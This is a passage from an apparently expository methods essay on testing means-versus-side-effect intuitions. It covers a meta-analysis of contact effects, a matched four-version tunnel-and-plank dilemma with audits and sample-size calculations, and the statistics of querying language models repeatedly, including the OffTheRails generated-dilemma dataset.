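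Feltz and May also compared studies with and without physical contact. Results from rating scales are in standard deviations, and results from yes-or-no questions are log odds ratios. The table gives the figures as printed in the copy they posted online.

| Type of study | Contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same people | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Ratings, different people | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.20) | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.80) |
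| Yes-or-no answers | 2.97 (1.50 to 2.45) | 0.78 (0.13 to 1.44) |

All three types of study show a much smaller effect without contact. The figure of 2.97 is a mistake, since an estimate can't lie outside its own confidence interval. The interval and the z value of 8.14 printed with it show what the figure should be. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

- Middle of the interval: (1.50 + 2.45) / 2 = 1.975
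- Standard error: (2.45 − 1.50) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.242
- Estimate, from the z value: 8.14 × 0.242 = 1.97

The first digit is therefore probably a typing error. The paper's test of the difference between contact and no contact gives a value of 8.25. The corrected estimate implies about 8.3, while 2.97 would imply about 28.

The error also affects the odds ratio of 19.48 that the paper reports with contact. That is the exponential of 2.97, whereas the exponential of 1.97 is about 7.2. Suppose that 72% of readers approve of a side-effect case, as in the weight version that Hauser and colleagues tested. Approval of the matching means case would then be 26% with an odds ratio of 7.2, but 12% with 19.48. Without contact, the odds ratio is 2.18 and approval would be 54%.

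The corrected figure also agrees with the rating studies. Multiplying the log odds ratios by 0.55, the conversion used earlier for the loop pair, gives 1.08 with contact and 0.43 without it, close to the 0.99 and 0.41 from studies in which different people rated the two cases.

The estimate of 0.41 is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on one of the nine studies of this type without contact. That study, by Waldmann and Wiegmann (2010), reported an effect of 2.52, and the width of its interval suggests it had about 15 readers per version. None of the other eight had an effect above 0.62, and their precision-weighted average is about 0.24. The interval for all nine starts at only 0.02, and the printed p-value is 0.02, although the z value of 2.04 implies 0.04.

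Feltz and May also estimate that over 90% of the variation in each of the three analyses reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Contact accounts for only part of these differences. Among the no-contact studies with yes-or-no questions, the log odds ratios range from −0.38 to 3.50. The pooled figure is therefore an average over very different stories and doesn't predict the effect in a new pair.

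The search for the meta-analysis ended before Ludwig and colleagues ran their three experiments and before the 45-country replication, so the pooled figures include neither. There seems to be no later meta-analysis of the same distinction.

### What "no contact" means

Feltz and May separately coded the studies for contact, agreed on 95% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. They used a broad, everyday notion of bodily contact rather than a narrower one such as personal force. Under their stated rule, a study counted as a contact study if the means case involved contact and the side-effect case did not. A no-contact study could therefore have contact in both cases or in neither.

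The coding doesn't always follow the rule. One of the two rows for Greene and colleagues has an effect of 0.58, which matches the difference between the obstacle push and the obstacle collision. Joe's body hits the man in both stories, yet Feltz and May coded the study as having contact. They did something similar with Christensen and colleagues, who have one row with contact (0.60) and one without (0.15). These seem to be the personal and impersonal dilemmas, so the means and side-effect dilemmas in each row are either both personal or both impersonal.

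The contact group therefore mixes two designs. In some studies, such as those that compare the switch with the push, contact occurs only in the means case. If contact itself lowers approval, the gap in these studies will be wide even if contact doesn't change how people respond to intention. In other studies, both cases involve contact, and a wider gap there suggests that contact or force strengthens the effect of intention. The pooled figures don't separate these two possibilities.

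Removing contact also leaves several confounds. The pairs in the no-contact group include the following:

- Evan and Dennis, who differ in whether they redirect the boxcar and in the order of harm and rescue.
- The loop pair of Hauser and colleagues, in which only one text calls the victim a heavy object.
- Waldmann and Dieterich's comparison of a side track with a loop, in which the track layout and event order also change.

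One row for Cushman and Young has an effect of −0.03 and an interval about as wide as a sample of 20 people would give. It probably reports the harmless versions, in which a driver knocks over a rock. If so, the no-contact group includes a control condition that should show no moral effect, though a sample that small can hardly change the group's average.

These flaws could change the gap in different directions. The phrase "heavy object" may widen it, while readers who miss that the man on the loop stops the trolley would narrow it. The figures of 0.24 and 0.41 estimate how much lower people rate means cases in stories without contact, but the effect of intention alone could be smaller or larger.

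### Three readings of the result

Feltz and May offer three interpretations of the drop in the effect without contact. The sceptical one is that people don't object to the mere fact that someone is used as a means. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, Greene suggests that a mental alarm responds to typical acts of violence, and that intention, force and action are parts of one pattern rather than separate criteria. If so, the small effect without contact might be a kind of error, which would again undercut the use of common intuitions to defend double effect.

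Feltz and May doubt this reading because the effect persists without contact and also appears in stories about damaged property or lost money, where nobody is hurt. The first reason is weak as long as other confounds could produce the remaining gap. The burning story is better evidence, because intention changed ratings by more than a point with or without contact, but it is only one story. The stories about property are harder for the sceptic to explain, since an alarm tuned to violence shouldn't respond to them.

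On the non-sceptical reading, people do care whether harm is a means, and contact only helps them notice that it is. Feltz and May compare this to seeing colour. People have to open their eyes to see that an object is red, but open eyes aren't a reason to call it red. They point out that defenders of double effect have not usually thought the distinction hard to see, and would have to revise that view if they accepted this reading.

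People's difficulty in explaining their ratings fits the idea that contact makes the agent's plan easier to see, but the harmless versions of Cushman and Young's dilemmas count against it. In those versions, people rated an outcome as about equally intended whether or not the agent touched the object (3.05 with contact and 3.00 without). The same people still saw a clear difference in intention between means and side effects when there was no contact. A stronger test would add a sentence to a no-contact story saying outright that the rescue depends on the victim. If the idea is right, the effect of intention should then grow to about the size found with contact.

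On the moderately sceptical reading, people respond mainly to the combination of contact and harm as a means. Feltz and May suggest four ways this could work. One is that people evolved to react to typical violence, which includes harm as a means. Another is that people judge how involved the agent is in the outcome, and contact and planning both make the agent seem more involved.

The third possibility is that people differ. If half of them drew a sharp distinction (an effect of 1) and the other half drew none, the average effect would be 0.5. Researchers can't detect this from averages alone, but if each person judges many pairs, they can check whether the same people show the gap from one pair to the next. The 2006 experiment has suitable data because every participant judged six intention pairs.

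The fourth possibility is that people distinguish means from side effects only for some moral rules. They may think nobody is entitled to risk another person's death either way, but make the distinction more sharply where some risk is normally acceptable, as with pollution or property damage. Feltz cites his own experiments on euthanasia, in which people's judgments depended on whether the patient had asked to die, not on whether the death was a means. Too few studies in the meta-analysis used stories about anything but death for the researchers to test this idea.

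All four versions assume that contact changes how much intention matters. The pooled data also fit a simpler account, in which contact and intention each lower approval separately and most contact studies change both at once. Only experiments that cross intention with contact or force can tell these accounts apart, and their results conflict.

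## How is a controlled pair written and checked?

A clean test of both intention and force needs four versions of one story that otherwise differ as little as possible. The set below is a new example and has not been tested on readers. It changes the victim's causal role and keeps the agent's beliefs correct.

### Four versions of one story

Water is rushing towards five workers. A plank can sweep a sixth worker into the water and then fall in behind him, so that both end up at a narrow gap. One sentence determines whether the worker or the plank dams the gap. Because the plank is in every version, the author doesn't have to add an object to the side-effect case, as Mikhail did when he put a weight on the loop. The plank is also rigid, so pushing it into the victim counts as personal force, but a motor can move it along the same path without personal force.

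Bold type marks the words that differ.

Means, with force:

> A wall has burst in a tunnel, and water is rushing down a channel towards five trapped workers. Rosa is on a walkway above the channel. A sixth worker is standing at the end of the walkway, and a loose plank lies between them. Neither of them is in danger. Rosa can slide the plank forward by **pushing it with both hands**. The plank will sweep the sixth worker into the channel and fall in behind him. The water will carry both to a narrow gap, and he will die when he hits it. Of the two, only the **worker** is wide enough to dam the gap, so the five will live. If Rosa does nothing, the five will drown and the sixth worker will live. There is no time to warn anyone, and nothing else, not even Rosa herself, could dam the gap. Rosa knows all this.

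Side effect, with force:

> A wall has burst in a tunnel, and water is rushing down a channel towards five workers who cannot get out. Rosa is on a walkway above the channel. A sixth worker is standing at the end of the walkway, and a loose plank lies between them. Neither of them is in danger. Rosa can slide the plank forward by **pushing it with both of her hands**. The plank will sweep the sixth worker into the channel and fall in behind him. The water will carry both to a narrow gap, and he will die when he hits it. Of the two, only the **plank** is wide enough to dam the gap and hold back the water, so the five will live. If Rosa does nothing, the five will drown and the sixth worker will live. There is no time to warn anyone, and nothing else, not even Rosa, could dam the gap. Rosa knows all this.

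Means, without force:

> A wall has burst in a tunnel, and water is rushing down a channel towards five workers who cannot get out. Rosa is on a walkway above the channel. A sixth worker is standing at the end of the walkway, and a loose plank lies between them. Neither is in danger. Rosa can slide the plank forward by **pressing a button that starts a motor**. The plank will sweep the sixth worker into the channel and fall in behind him. The water will carry both to a narrow gap, and he will die when he hits it. Of the two, only the **worker** is wide enough to dam the gap and hold back the water. The five will then live. If Rosa does nothing, the five will drown and the sixth worker will live. There is no time to warn anyone, and nothing else, not even Rosa, could dam the gap. Rosa knows all this.

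Side effect, without force:

> A wall has burst in a tunnel, and water is rushing down a channel towards five workers who cannot get out. Rosa is on a walkway above the channel. A sixth worker stands at the end of the walkway, and a loose plank lies between them. Neither of them is in danger. Rosa can slide the plank forward by **pressing a button that starts a motor**. The plank will sweep the sixth worker into the channel and fall in behind him. The water will carry both to a narrow gap, and he will die when he hits it. Of the two, only the **plank** is wide enough to dam the gap and hold back the water. The five will then live. If Rosa does nothing, the five will drown and the sixth worker will live. There is no time to warn anyone, and nothing else, not even Rosa, could dam the gap. Rosa knows all this.

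All four end with the same question: "Is it morally acceptable for Rosa to slide the plank forward?"

Each story is 158 words long. Changing the intention takes one word, and changing the force takes seven.

The text says "pushing" because "shoving" is harsher and might draw disapproval by itself. "With both of her hands" suggests that Rosa keeps hold of the plank until it hits the worker. If she only set it sliding, the case would be closer to throwing, and Greene and colleagues left open whether throwing counts as personal force. The sentence about Rosa herself stops readers from suggesting that she jump in, as a similar note about Joe does in the footbridge text. The text includes "Rosa knows all this" because if she were mistaken, her plan would not match the facts.

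To check that a death is a means in one version and a side effect in the other, Christensen and colleagues split the act into five parts and ask a question about each.

| Question | Means versions | Side-effect versions |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do? | Slides the plank | Slides the plank |
| With what intention? | To get the worker into the gap | To get the plank into the gap |
| Does a separate mechanism kill the victim? | Yes, the water | Yes, the water |
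| How does the victim die? | He hits the gap | He hits the gap |
| Why do the others survive? | His body dams the gap | The plank dams the gap |

The answers differ only in the second and fifth rows. All five answers differ between the burning building and sinking ship dilemmas, which Christensen and colleagues use to illustrate the method.

### Auditing the set

Auditors check whether each feature changes when the intention changes, and then whether it changes when the force changes.

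| Feature | Means compared with side effect | Push compared with button |
|---|---|---|
| What dams the gap | Differs, as planned | Same |
| Personal force | Same | Differs, as planned |
| Contact with the victim | None in either | None in either |
| Distance | Same | Probably differs |
| What the agent moves | The plank | The plank |
| Event order | Act, harm, rescue | Act, harm, rescue |
| Numbers | One dies, five live | One dies, five live |
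| Who benefits | Only the five | Only the five |
| Would the victim otherwise live? | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty in the text | Every outcome certain | Every outcome certain |
| How believable the rescue is | Differs | May differ |
| Length | 158 words | 158 words |
| Wording about the victim | Differs slightly | Same |

The most serious confound is believability. A plank makes a better dam than a human body, so readers may doubt the rescue more in the means versions and disapprove for that reason. The word "only" is meant to make them accept that the rescue would work, but they may still doubt it.

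The wording about the victim also introduces a small unintended difference. The means versions describe him as "wide enough to dam the gap", which is a mild form of the "heavy object" problem in the loop pair, while the side-effect versions imply that he is too narrow. Readers may therefore picture a larger man in one version and a larger plank in the other. The gap also closes slightly sooner when the worker dams it, because the plank arrives behind him, but he dies before the rescue in both versions.

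The main unintended difference between the push and button versions is distance. Rosa has to follow the plank as she pushes it, so she ends up near the worker, but she can press the button without moving. Greene and colleagues found no significant difference between a nearby and a remote trapdoor, so this probably matters little. The motor also adds a step between Rosa and the harm, and the motor could fail.

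Rosa aims at the worker in the means versions and at the plank in the side-effect versions. Rewording can't remove this difference, because a plan that uses someone includes doing something to him. But her movement stays the same when her intention changes, unlike Joe's in the obstacle pair.

In the means versions, as in the footbridge case, the rescue depends on the collision and not strictly on the death. A philosopher who therefore considers the death a side effect will reject the labels and would prefer the badge that monitors Omar's heart.

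The audit also shows that, in every version, Rosa endangers a man who was safe, and she never touches him. The set therefore cannot measure whether intention would have a different effect if she turned an existing threat towards him or pushed him with her hands.

### Checks on the text

The first check is blind coding. Several coders who don't know the hypothesis each read one version and answer factual questions, such as what stopped the water, whether Rosa touched the worker, how far away she was when he fell, and whether he died before the five were safe. They shouldn't compare versions, because the single changed word would reveal what the study varies. If the coders disagree about a feature, the wording is ambiguous, and the author can fix it before anyone judges the act.

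Researchers should report the agreement rate for each feature, because with a single figure for a dozen features, readers could miss that every disagreement was about distance. Counting the words is enough to check whether two texts are equally long. A significance test is not useful here because the question is only about those two texts, not a population of texts.

Emotional impact is also worth checking. Christensen and colleagues had 62 students rate how arousing each of their 46 dilemmas was, without asking for a moral judgment. On a seven-point scale, dilemmas in which the agent's own life was at stake averaged 6.02 and the others 5.70. Personal dilemmas were slightly more arousing than impersonal ones (5.92 against 5.83), and intention made no significant difference overall. If the push version of the plank story upsets readers more than the button version, the cause may be a flaw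 in the text or the effect of personal force itself.

The second check is on the manipulation itself. After judging the act, readers answer two questions:

- If the sixth worker had not been on the walkway and Rosa had slid the plank forward, would the five have lived? (No in the means versions, yes in the side-effect versions.)
- Did the strength of Rosa's own arms push the plank into the worker? (Yes in the push versions, no in the button versions.)

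Both questions ask about facts. Asking whether Rosa intended the death would be less useful, because people who disapprove of an act are more likely to call its results intentional. They come last so that they don't draw readers' attention to the feature under study.

Readers could easily overlook one changed word. Suppose intention shifts ratings by 0.41 standard deviations, but 30% of readers in the means versions don't notice that the worker is the dam and answer as if the plank were. The measured gap would shrink to about 0.29, and the experiment would need roughly twice as many readers to detect it. If a trial run shows many such mistakes, the author can add a second sentence to every version. The means versions would say "Without the sixth worker, sliding the plank would not save the five", and the others would say "would still save the five". The versions would then differ by more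 than one word, but they would be easier to understand.

If more people fail the check in the means versions than in the side-effect versions, dropping everyone who fails leaves a more attentive group in the means versions, and random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. It is better to revise the text until few people fail, and then report the results with and without those who did.

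### The question, and disbelief

The third check is that the final question is identical in every cell, because small changes in wording can change people's answers. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work in which people judged acts more severely when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They also cite studies in which "Would you…?" and "Is it acceptable to…?" drew different answers.

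A question that names the act won't fit every version if the act varies. Greene and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable for Joe to push the workman off the footbridge "in order to avoid the deaths of the five workmen". The verb "push" doesn't fit a trapdoor version, and "in order to" describes Joe's plan. "Slide the plank forward" is accurate in all four of Rosa's versions and doesn't describe the death as a means or a side effect.

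Christensen and colleagues would want the question to mention the harm and the benefit. An author could add "knowing that one worker will die and five will live" rather than "so that one worker dies and five live", because "so that" makes the death sound like part of the purpose.

The fourth check is for disbelief. People who have already judged the act may estimate the outcome in a way that justifies their judgement, so a separate group reads the stories and estimates the outcome without judging the act. If that group thinks the plank is far more likely to hold than the worker, the author should change the story rather than rely on a statistical correction. For example, every version could give the worker a large padded suit.

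Christensen and colleagues also suggest using the instructions to tell participants that the stories resemble situations in the news or in novels, and that they should judge the proposed solution on the information given. They put the statement that no alternative exists in the instructions instead of the stories, because people who read many dilemmas will tire of it, and including it in only some would bias the comparison. A sentence in the text is safer for a single story, but the general instruction is better for a set of ten, provided that no story leaves an obvious way out, such as Rosa jumping in herself.

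### Several cover stories

The last check is to repeat the design in other stories, because an experiment that uses only Rosa's story tests one instance of harm as a means, no matter how many people read it.

Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that a study using one man and one woman to test the effect of gender, or one child and one adult to test the effect of age, has a functional sample size of one, regardless of the number of participants. The result may come from something peculiar to the individuals chosen to represent each group.

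Research on child witnesses shows how results can depend on the particular people or texts a study uses. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some the reverse. Most used a single child and a single adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues then showed jurors 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, and a randomly chosen child had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had therefore compared particular people rather than age groups. The conflicting results on the loop pair may have arisen in a similar way, since each laboratory wrote its own texts.

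Wells and Windschitl are less worried when the same stimulus appears in every condition, as when people judge one face in two different ways. This partly protects a matched set, because Rosa, the tunnel and the walkway are the same in all four versions. The risk remains only in the changed words. "The worker dams the gap" stands for the whole category of harm as a means, but it also suggests a human dam, which may strike people as absurd or grotesque.

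Researchers often overlook the possibility that an effect comes from the particular example used rather than the category it represents. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed psychology students and faculty a fictional study in which passers-by gave directions to a man more often than to a woman, and asked whether it showed an effect of gender. Respondents largely missed the problem unless it was made obvious. One way to make it obvious is to name the example instead of the category. "People object to using a person as a means" sounds like a finding, but "people objected more when the worker dammed the gap than when the plank did" makes a reader wonder what else was odd about the worker.

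Researchers disagree about how to choose and analyse the stories. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends analysing stimuli as a sample, as researchers do with participants, so that the uncertainty in the result includes the variation between stimuli. The aim is then to learn whether the effect would appear in other stories from the same population.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks that this aim has misled researchers for 60 years. He argues that it matters more whether the chosen stimuli produce an effect for the hypothesised reason. On his view, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough, and their average effect matters less than whether they agree. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), which he wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, develops this argument and introduces a procedure for selecting stimuli systematically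 from predefined groups, along with a form for disclosing how they were selected.

Simonsohn's example is a 2022 study that used 20 pairs of short stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when it was intentional. The average rating was 3.20 for one kind of story and 2.55 for the other, a highly significant difference. Simonsohn plotted each pair separately and found that nearly half didn't show the effect. The largest difference came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either to cope with emotional pain or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the intentional injury to help him, which would be a confound and not an effect of blame.

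For intention pairs, Simonsohn's concern seems more urgent, because there is no agreed population of means cases to sample from. But the two approaches are compatible. An author can plot the gap for every story, compare the spread with what chance would produce if all the true gaps were equal, and still test the average gap with stories as the units. Greene and colleagues ran that last test when they reanalysed the 19 older dilemmas.

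The six intention pairs that Cushman, Young and Hauser tested in 2006 show the difference it makes. Treating each story's gap as one observation gives:

- Average gap: 0.46
- Standard deviation between stories: 0.34
- Standard error: 0.34 / √6 = 0.14
- 95% interval, using 2.57 for six observations: 0.46 ± 0.36, or about 0.10 to 0.81

The data still support an effect of intention in stories of this kind, but its size is uncertain even though 332 people rated every story. Most of the uncertainty comes from the burning story, and adding more raters would not reduce it.

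Someone who reads two versions of the same story will often repeat their first answer, as Hauser and colleagues found with the loop pair. It is safer to show each person all ten stories in one version each, rotating the four versions so that they appear equally often. People may still notice the common pattern after a few stories, so the analysis should check whether the first story they read gives the same result as the later ones.

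### How many readers, and how many stories

For a comparison between two groups of different people, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a formula short enough to memorise. With d as the gap in standard deviations, it becomes:

n per group ≈ 16 / d²

Lehr's rule of 16 / d² people per group gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The observed gap must exceed about 2 standard errors to be significant. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.84 in total. With n people per group, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations, so n = 2 × 2.84² / d², which is about 16 / d². For a 90% chance, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21.

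| True gap in standard deviations | Readers per version, 80% chance | Readers per version, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 95 | 125 |
| 0.24 | 278 | 365 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 525 |

The first row uses Feltz and May's pooled estimate for studies that collected ratings, used cases without contact, and gave the two cases to different people. The second row leaves out the one extreme result and is the safer basis for planning. MRC CBU's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* adds 2 to the formula, which gives 402 for a gap of 0.2.

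These figures count people who remain after exclusions. Bago and colleagues lost 80.6% of their sample, mostly because people already knew trolley dilemmas. At that rate, 95 usable readers per version would require about 490 recruits. A story about a flooded tunnel is less familiar than one about a trolley, but people may recognise the type of dilemma.

Testing whether force changes the effect of intention takes more readers, because the interaction is a difference between two differences and its standard error combines the noise of all four versions. The formula for readers per version becomes 32 / d², where d is now the size of the interaction. If the gap between means and side effect is 0.41 when Rosa pushes the plank and zero when she presses the button, the interaction is 0.41, and each version needs 190 readers, or about 760 in all.

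This matches the rule on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that a study testing whether an effect disappears needs at least twice as many people per cell as the study that first found it. If the first study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a second study with the same number per cell has a 51% chance of detecting that it disappears. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, the second study needs four times as many people per cell. For Rosa, that would mean a gap of 0.41 with the push and 0.12 with the button, and nearly 390 readers per version.

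*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) gives a larger multiple because it starts from the sample needed to detect a main effect. With four versions, 190 readers in total can detect a main effect of 0.41, since half of them read a means version. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect in the same experiment. If it is also half as large, at about 0.2, detecting it requires four times the precision and therefore 16 times as many readers, or about 3,000.

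*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape. An author should therefore write down the four average ratings that each hypothesis predicts and calculate the sample size from them. Greene and colleagues found an interaction of about 0.6. A study based on that estimate would need 89 readers per version, but it would need about 356 if the true interaction were half as large.

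The number of stories is calculated separately. Each story supplies one gap, so Lehr's formula for a single sample applies, with 8 in place of 16: 8 × (standard deviation between stories / average gap)². For the six stories from 2006, this gives 8 × (0.34 / 0.46)², or between four and five. Lehr's accuracy table shows that the formula underestimates the number needed in such small samples. With six observations per group, the true chance of success is 72%, not 80%, so six to eight stories would be a more sensible minimum. If the average gap were half as large, the formula would give about 18.

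These are rough guesses because one unusual story accounts for most of the spread. They suggest that Simonsohn's five to ten stories would be enough to detect an average gap like the one from 2006, but probably not a much smaller one.

### Repeated answers from a language model

A researcher can easily ask a language model the same question a thousand times. The answers are not a sample of a thousand, though they can be mistaken for one.

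Suppose a model accepts Rosa's act in 70 of 100 runs when the plank dams the gap, and in 40 of 100 when the worker does. The 30-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it shows only that the model responds differently to these two texts. The cause might be that the second story uses a person as a means, or that a human body is less believable as a dam. Another 10,000 runs would measure the difference more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. Stories in which a person and an object are equally believable as what saves the five would help to separate the two explanations.

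Answers to the same story are more alike than answers to different stories, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. The design effect measures this loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula from survey sampling as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per story and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same story. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

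| Answers to each of ten stories | Total | Equivalent independent answers if ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 11 |

Collecting more than ten answers per story adds almost nothing. The effective number of observations cannot exceed the number of stories divided by ρ, the correlation between answers to the same story, and only more stories can raise that limit. If the model always answers a given story the same way, ρ is 1 and ten stories count as ten observations.

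*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) builds the same idea into a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly scores within a cluster vary together. When the scores are unrelated, the result equals the ordinary standard error, and when they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. In the plank set, a cluster contains all four versions of the story, their paraphrases and every answer to them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how models acquire harmful behaviour, likewise counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers drawn from it as one unit. In one of its measurements, 195 rows reduce to 75 units.

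For matched stories, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing the difference within each item. For Rosa's story, the researcher averages the model's repeated answers to each version, then subtracts the average for the means version from the average for the side-effect version to get one gap. Ten stories give ten gaps, and the researcher tests whether their average differs from zero. Repeated runs make each gap less noisy.

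The clustered formula is risky with so few stories. *GYROval* reports that such methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. A simple t-test on the ten gaps is safer because its threshold allows for the small number of gaps.

The number of models limits the conclusion in the same way. A hundred answers from one model come from a single judge, unlike answers from a hundred people who read about Rosa. The workflow paper therefore treats the model as the unit of analysis when a researcher averages its runs into a single score. An experiment with one model and ten stories can support a claim about that model, but a claim about language models in general needs several models, preferably from more than one developer.

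## Can a language model generate controlled pairs from a causal diagram?

A test of intention needs several stories, and anyone writing them by hand has to check each one as closely as the story of Rosa and the plank. A language model can write stories much faster, but its two versions of a story may differ in more than intention. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to get both speed and control by drawing a causal diagram, having a model fill in the details, and assembling the stories by rule. Their dataset, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios in eight versions each, or 400 items.

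### From a diagram to eight versions

The diagram is a causal graph, in which points stand for events and arrows run from causes to effects. The events are the agent's action, a harm, a good outcome and sometimes an outside cause of the harm. Fränken and colleagues chose three factors that they could express by changing the graph.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Causal structure | Means: the action causes the harm, which causes the good | Side effect: the action causes the good and also the harm |
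| Evitability | The harm happens only if the agent lets it or causes it | An outside cause would produce the harm anyway |
| Action | The agent causes the harm (commission) | The agent fails to prevent it (omission) |

Three factors with two settings each give eight conditions. Causal structure, which is either the chain or the fork described earlier, varies intention.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, first filled slots such as {agent}, {action}, {good} and {harm}, and named one cause of the harm that the agent could prevent and one that the agent could not. It then turned these into sentences that followed set patterns, such as "If {agent} does not {action}, {harm} would not happen". The researchers joined one sentence of each kind into a story. They could make an avoidable harm unavoidable by swapping only one sentence.

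Some of the same researchers had used this method to test whether models can keep track of what other people believe. Their poster, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), mentions as an advantage that the model filling the slots need not be good at the task the items test. GPT-4 can invent a park renovation without judging well whether it is permissible. But it has to tell a means from a side effect to fill the slots correctly, and it could not do this reliably when it wrote both structures in one answer.

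The researchers therefore requested the means and side-effect structures in separate calls to the model and supervised this stage themselves. The next stage, which varied evitability and action, needed no further supervision. The procedure controls those two factors more tightly than intention because the four versions with the same causal structure reuse the output of one call. The published procedure doesn't require the means and side-effect versions to share a harm or a victim.

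### Noor's park

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The table breaks this story into its parts. Fränken and colleagues print three Noor items, all means versions, so the middle column shortens one of them and the right-hand column is new text written to match it.

| Part | Means | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Noor can renovate a city park. | Noor can renovate a city park. |
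| Causal structure | As a means to better facilities, the renovation requires closing the park for a time, which will disappoint residents. | The renovation will bring better facilities. As a side effect, the park will close for a time, which will disappoint residents. |
| Evitability | If Noor does not renovate, this harm will not happen. | If Noor does not renovate, this harm will not happen. |
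| Action | Noor renovates the park. | Noor renovates the park. |

The other two published items each change one factor. In the unavoidable version, residents would lose the park anyway because the city has mandated construction. In the omission version, Noor's colleague has the opportunity to renovate the park, and Noor does not stop the renovation.

The published means version fails Thomson's vanishing test. If every resident moved away before the work began, the renovation would improve the facilities just as well. The builders need an empty park, but they don't need anyone to miss it. Adding one event to the graph makes this visible:

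- As labelled: renovate → residents lose the park → better facilities
- With the closure as a separate event: renovate → close the park → better facilities, and close the park → residents lose it

In the longer graph, the residents' loss is a side effect because it is on a branch that does not lead to the facilities. Under FitzPatrick's test, it might not be a side effect, because closing a park that people use arguably amounts to depriving them of it. Even on that view, their disappointment is a further effect of the closure.

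The two columns of the table therefore describe the same events and differ mainly in the phrases "as a means to" and "as a side effect". A reader who rated them differently might be responding to those phrases. The plank story avoids this problem because its versions state different facts about what dams the gap.

The omission items, which are half of all the items, have a different problem. The harm in them serves the colleague's plan, which Noor may not share, so calling the harm a means doesn't describe Noor's intention.

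### What people and models answered

Fränken and colleagues tested ten of the 50 scenarios, in all eight versions, on 100 people recruited online. Each person read 16 of the resulting 80 items, so 20 people rated each item. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the agent's conduct was morally permissible and that the agent intended the negative outcome. The table shows the difference in ratings between the settings of each factor, with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the researchers' statistical model.

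| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Commission minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As the researchers had predicted, people judged the act less permissible and the harm more intended when the harm was a necessary means. The effect on permissibility was small, about 2% of the scale's range. The six intention pairs that Cushman, Young and Hauser tested in 2006 gave an average gap of 0.46 on a seven-point scale, or nearly 8% of the range.

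Fränken and colleagues predicted that people would judge commissions more harshly than omissions, but people found commissions slightly more permissible. The difference was 0.08, almost as large as the 0.09 gap between means and side effects. They describe this as no credible effect, although the interval excludes zero, which was their criterion for the other predictions. They suggest that readers may have judged omissions differently because these items involve a second agent. If an incidental feature of the design can shift ratings by 0.08, it could also account for the gap between means and side effects.

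The gap might be larger in the quarter of items that resemble the trolley cases, where the agent acts and the victim would otherwise be safe. If intention mattered only in those items, an average gap of 0.09 across the set would correspond to a gap of 0.36 among them, or 9% of the scale. Christensen and colleagues similarly found that the gap between means and side-effect cases nearly disappeared when the victim would have died anyway. The published contrasts average over the other factors, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is larger in the trolley-like items of this set.

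The researchers also gave the 80 items to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, sampling 20 answers per item from GPT-4 and five from Claude. Like the human participants, both models rated the act less permissible and the harm more intended when the harm was a means or was avoidable. According to the poster, the correlations between human and model ratings ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. The models agreed with each other more on permissibility (0.63) than on intention (0.30).

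The intention ratings are hard to interpret because the models often chose the lowest rating or gave a neutral answer that amounted to a refusal. Neither answer shows whether a model had identified the harm as a means. GPT-4 also wrote the items, so its own phrasing may have been easier for it to classify than for a human reader.

Both models date from 2023. There seems to be no published rerun of OffTheRails on models from 2025 or 2026, so these results don't show how current models respond to its items. Studies of newer models often use the classic pair instead. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the footbridge push on the grounds that it uses a person as a mere means and that redirecting an existing threat is different. The classic pair confounds those two features. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language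 Models* (2025) also uses a pair in which the second act adds both personal force and the use of a person as a means.

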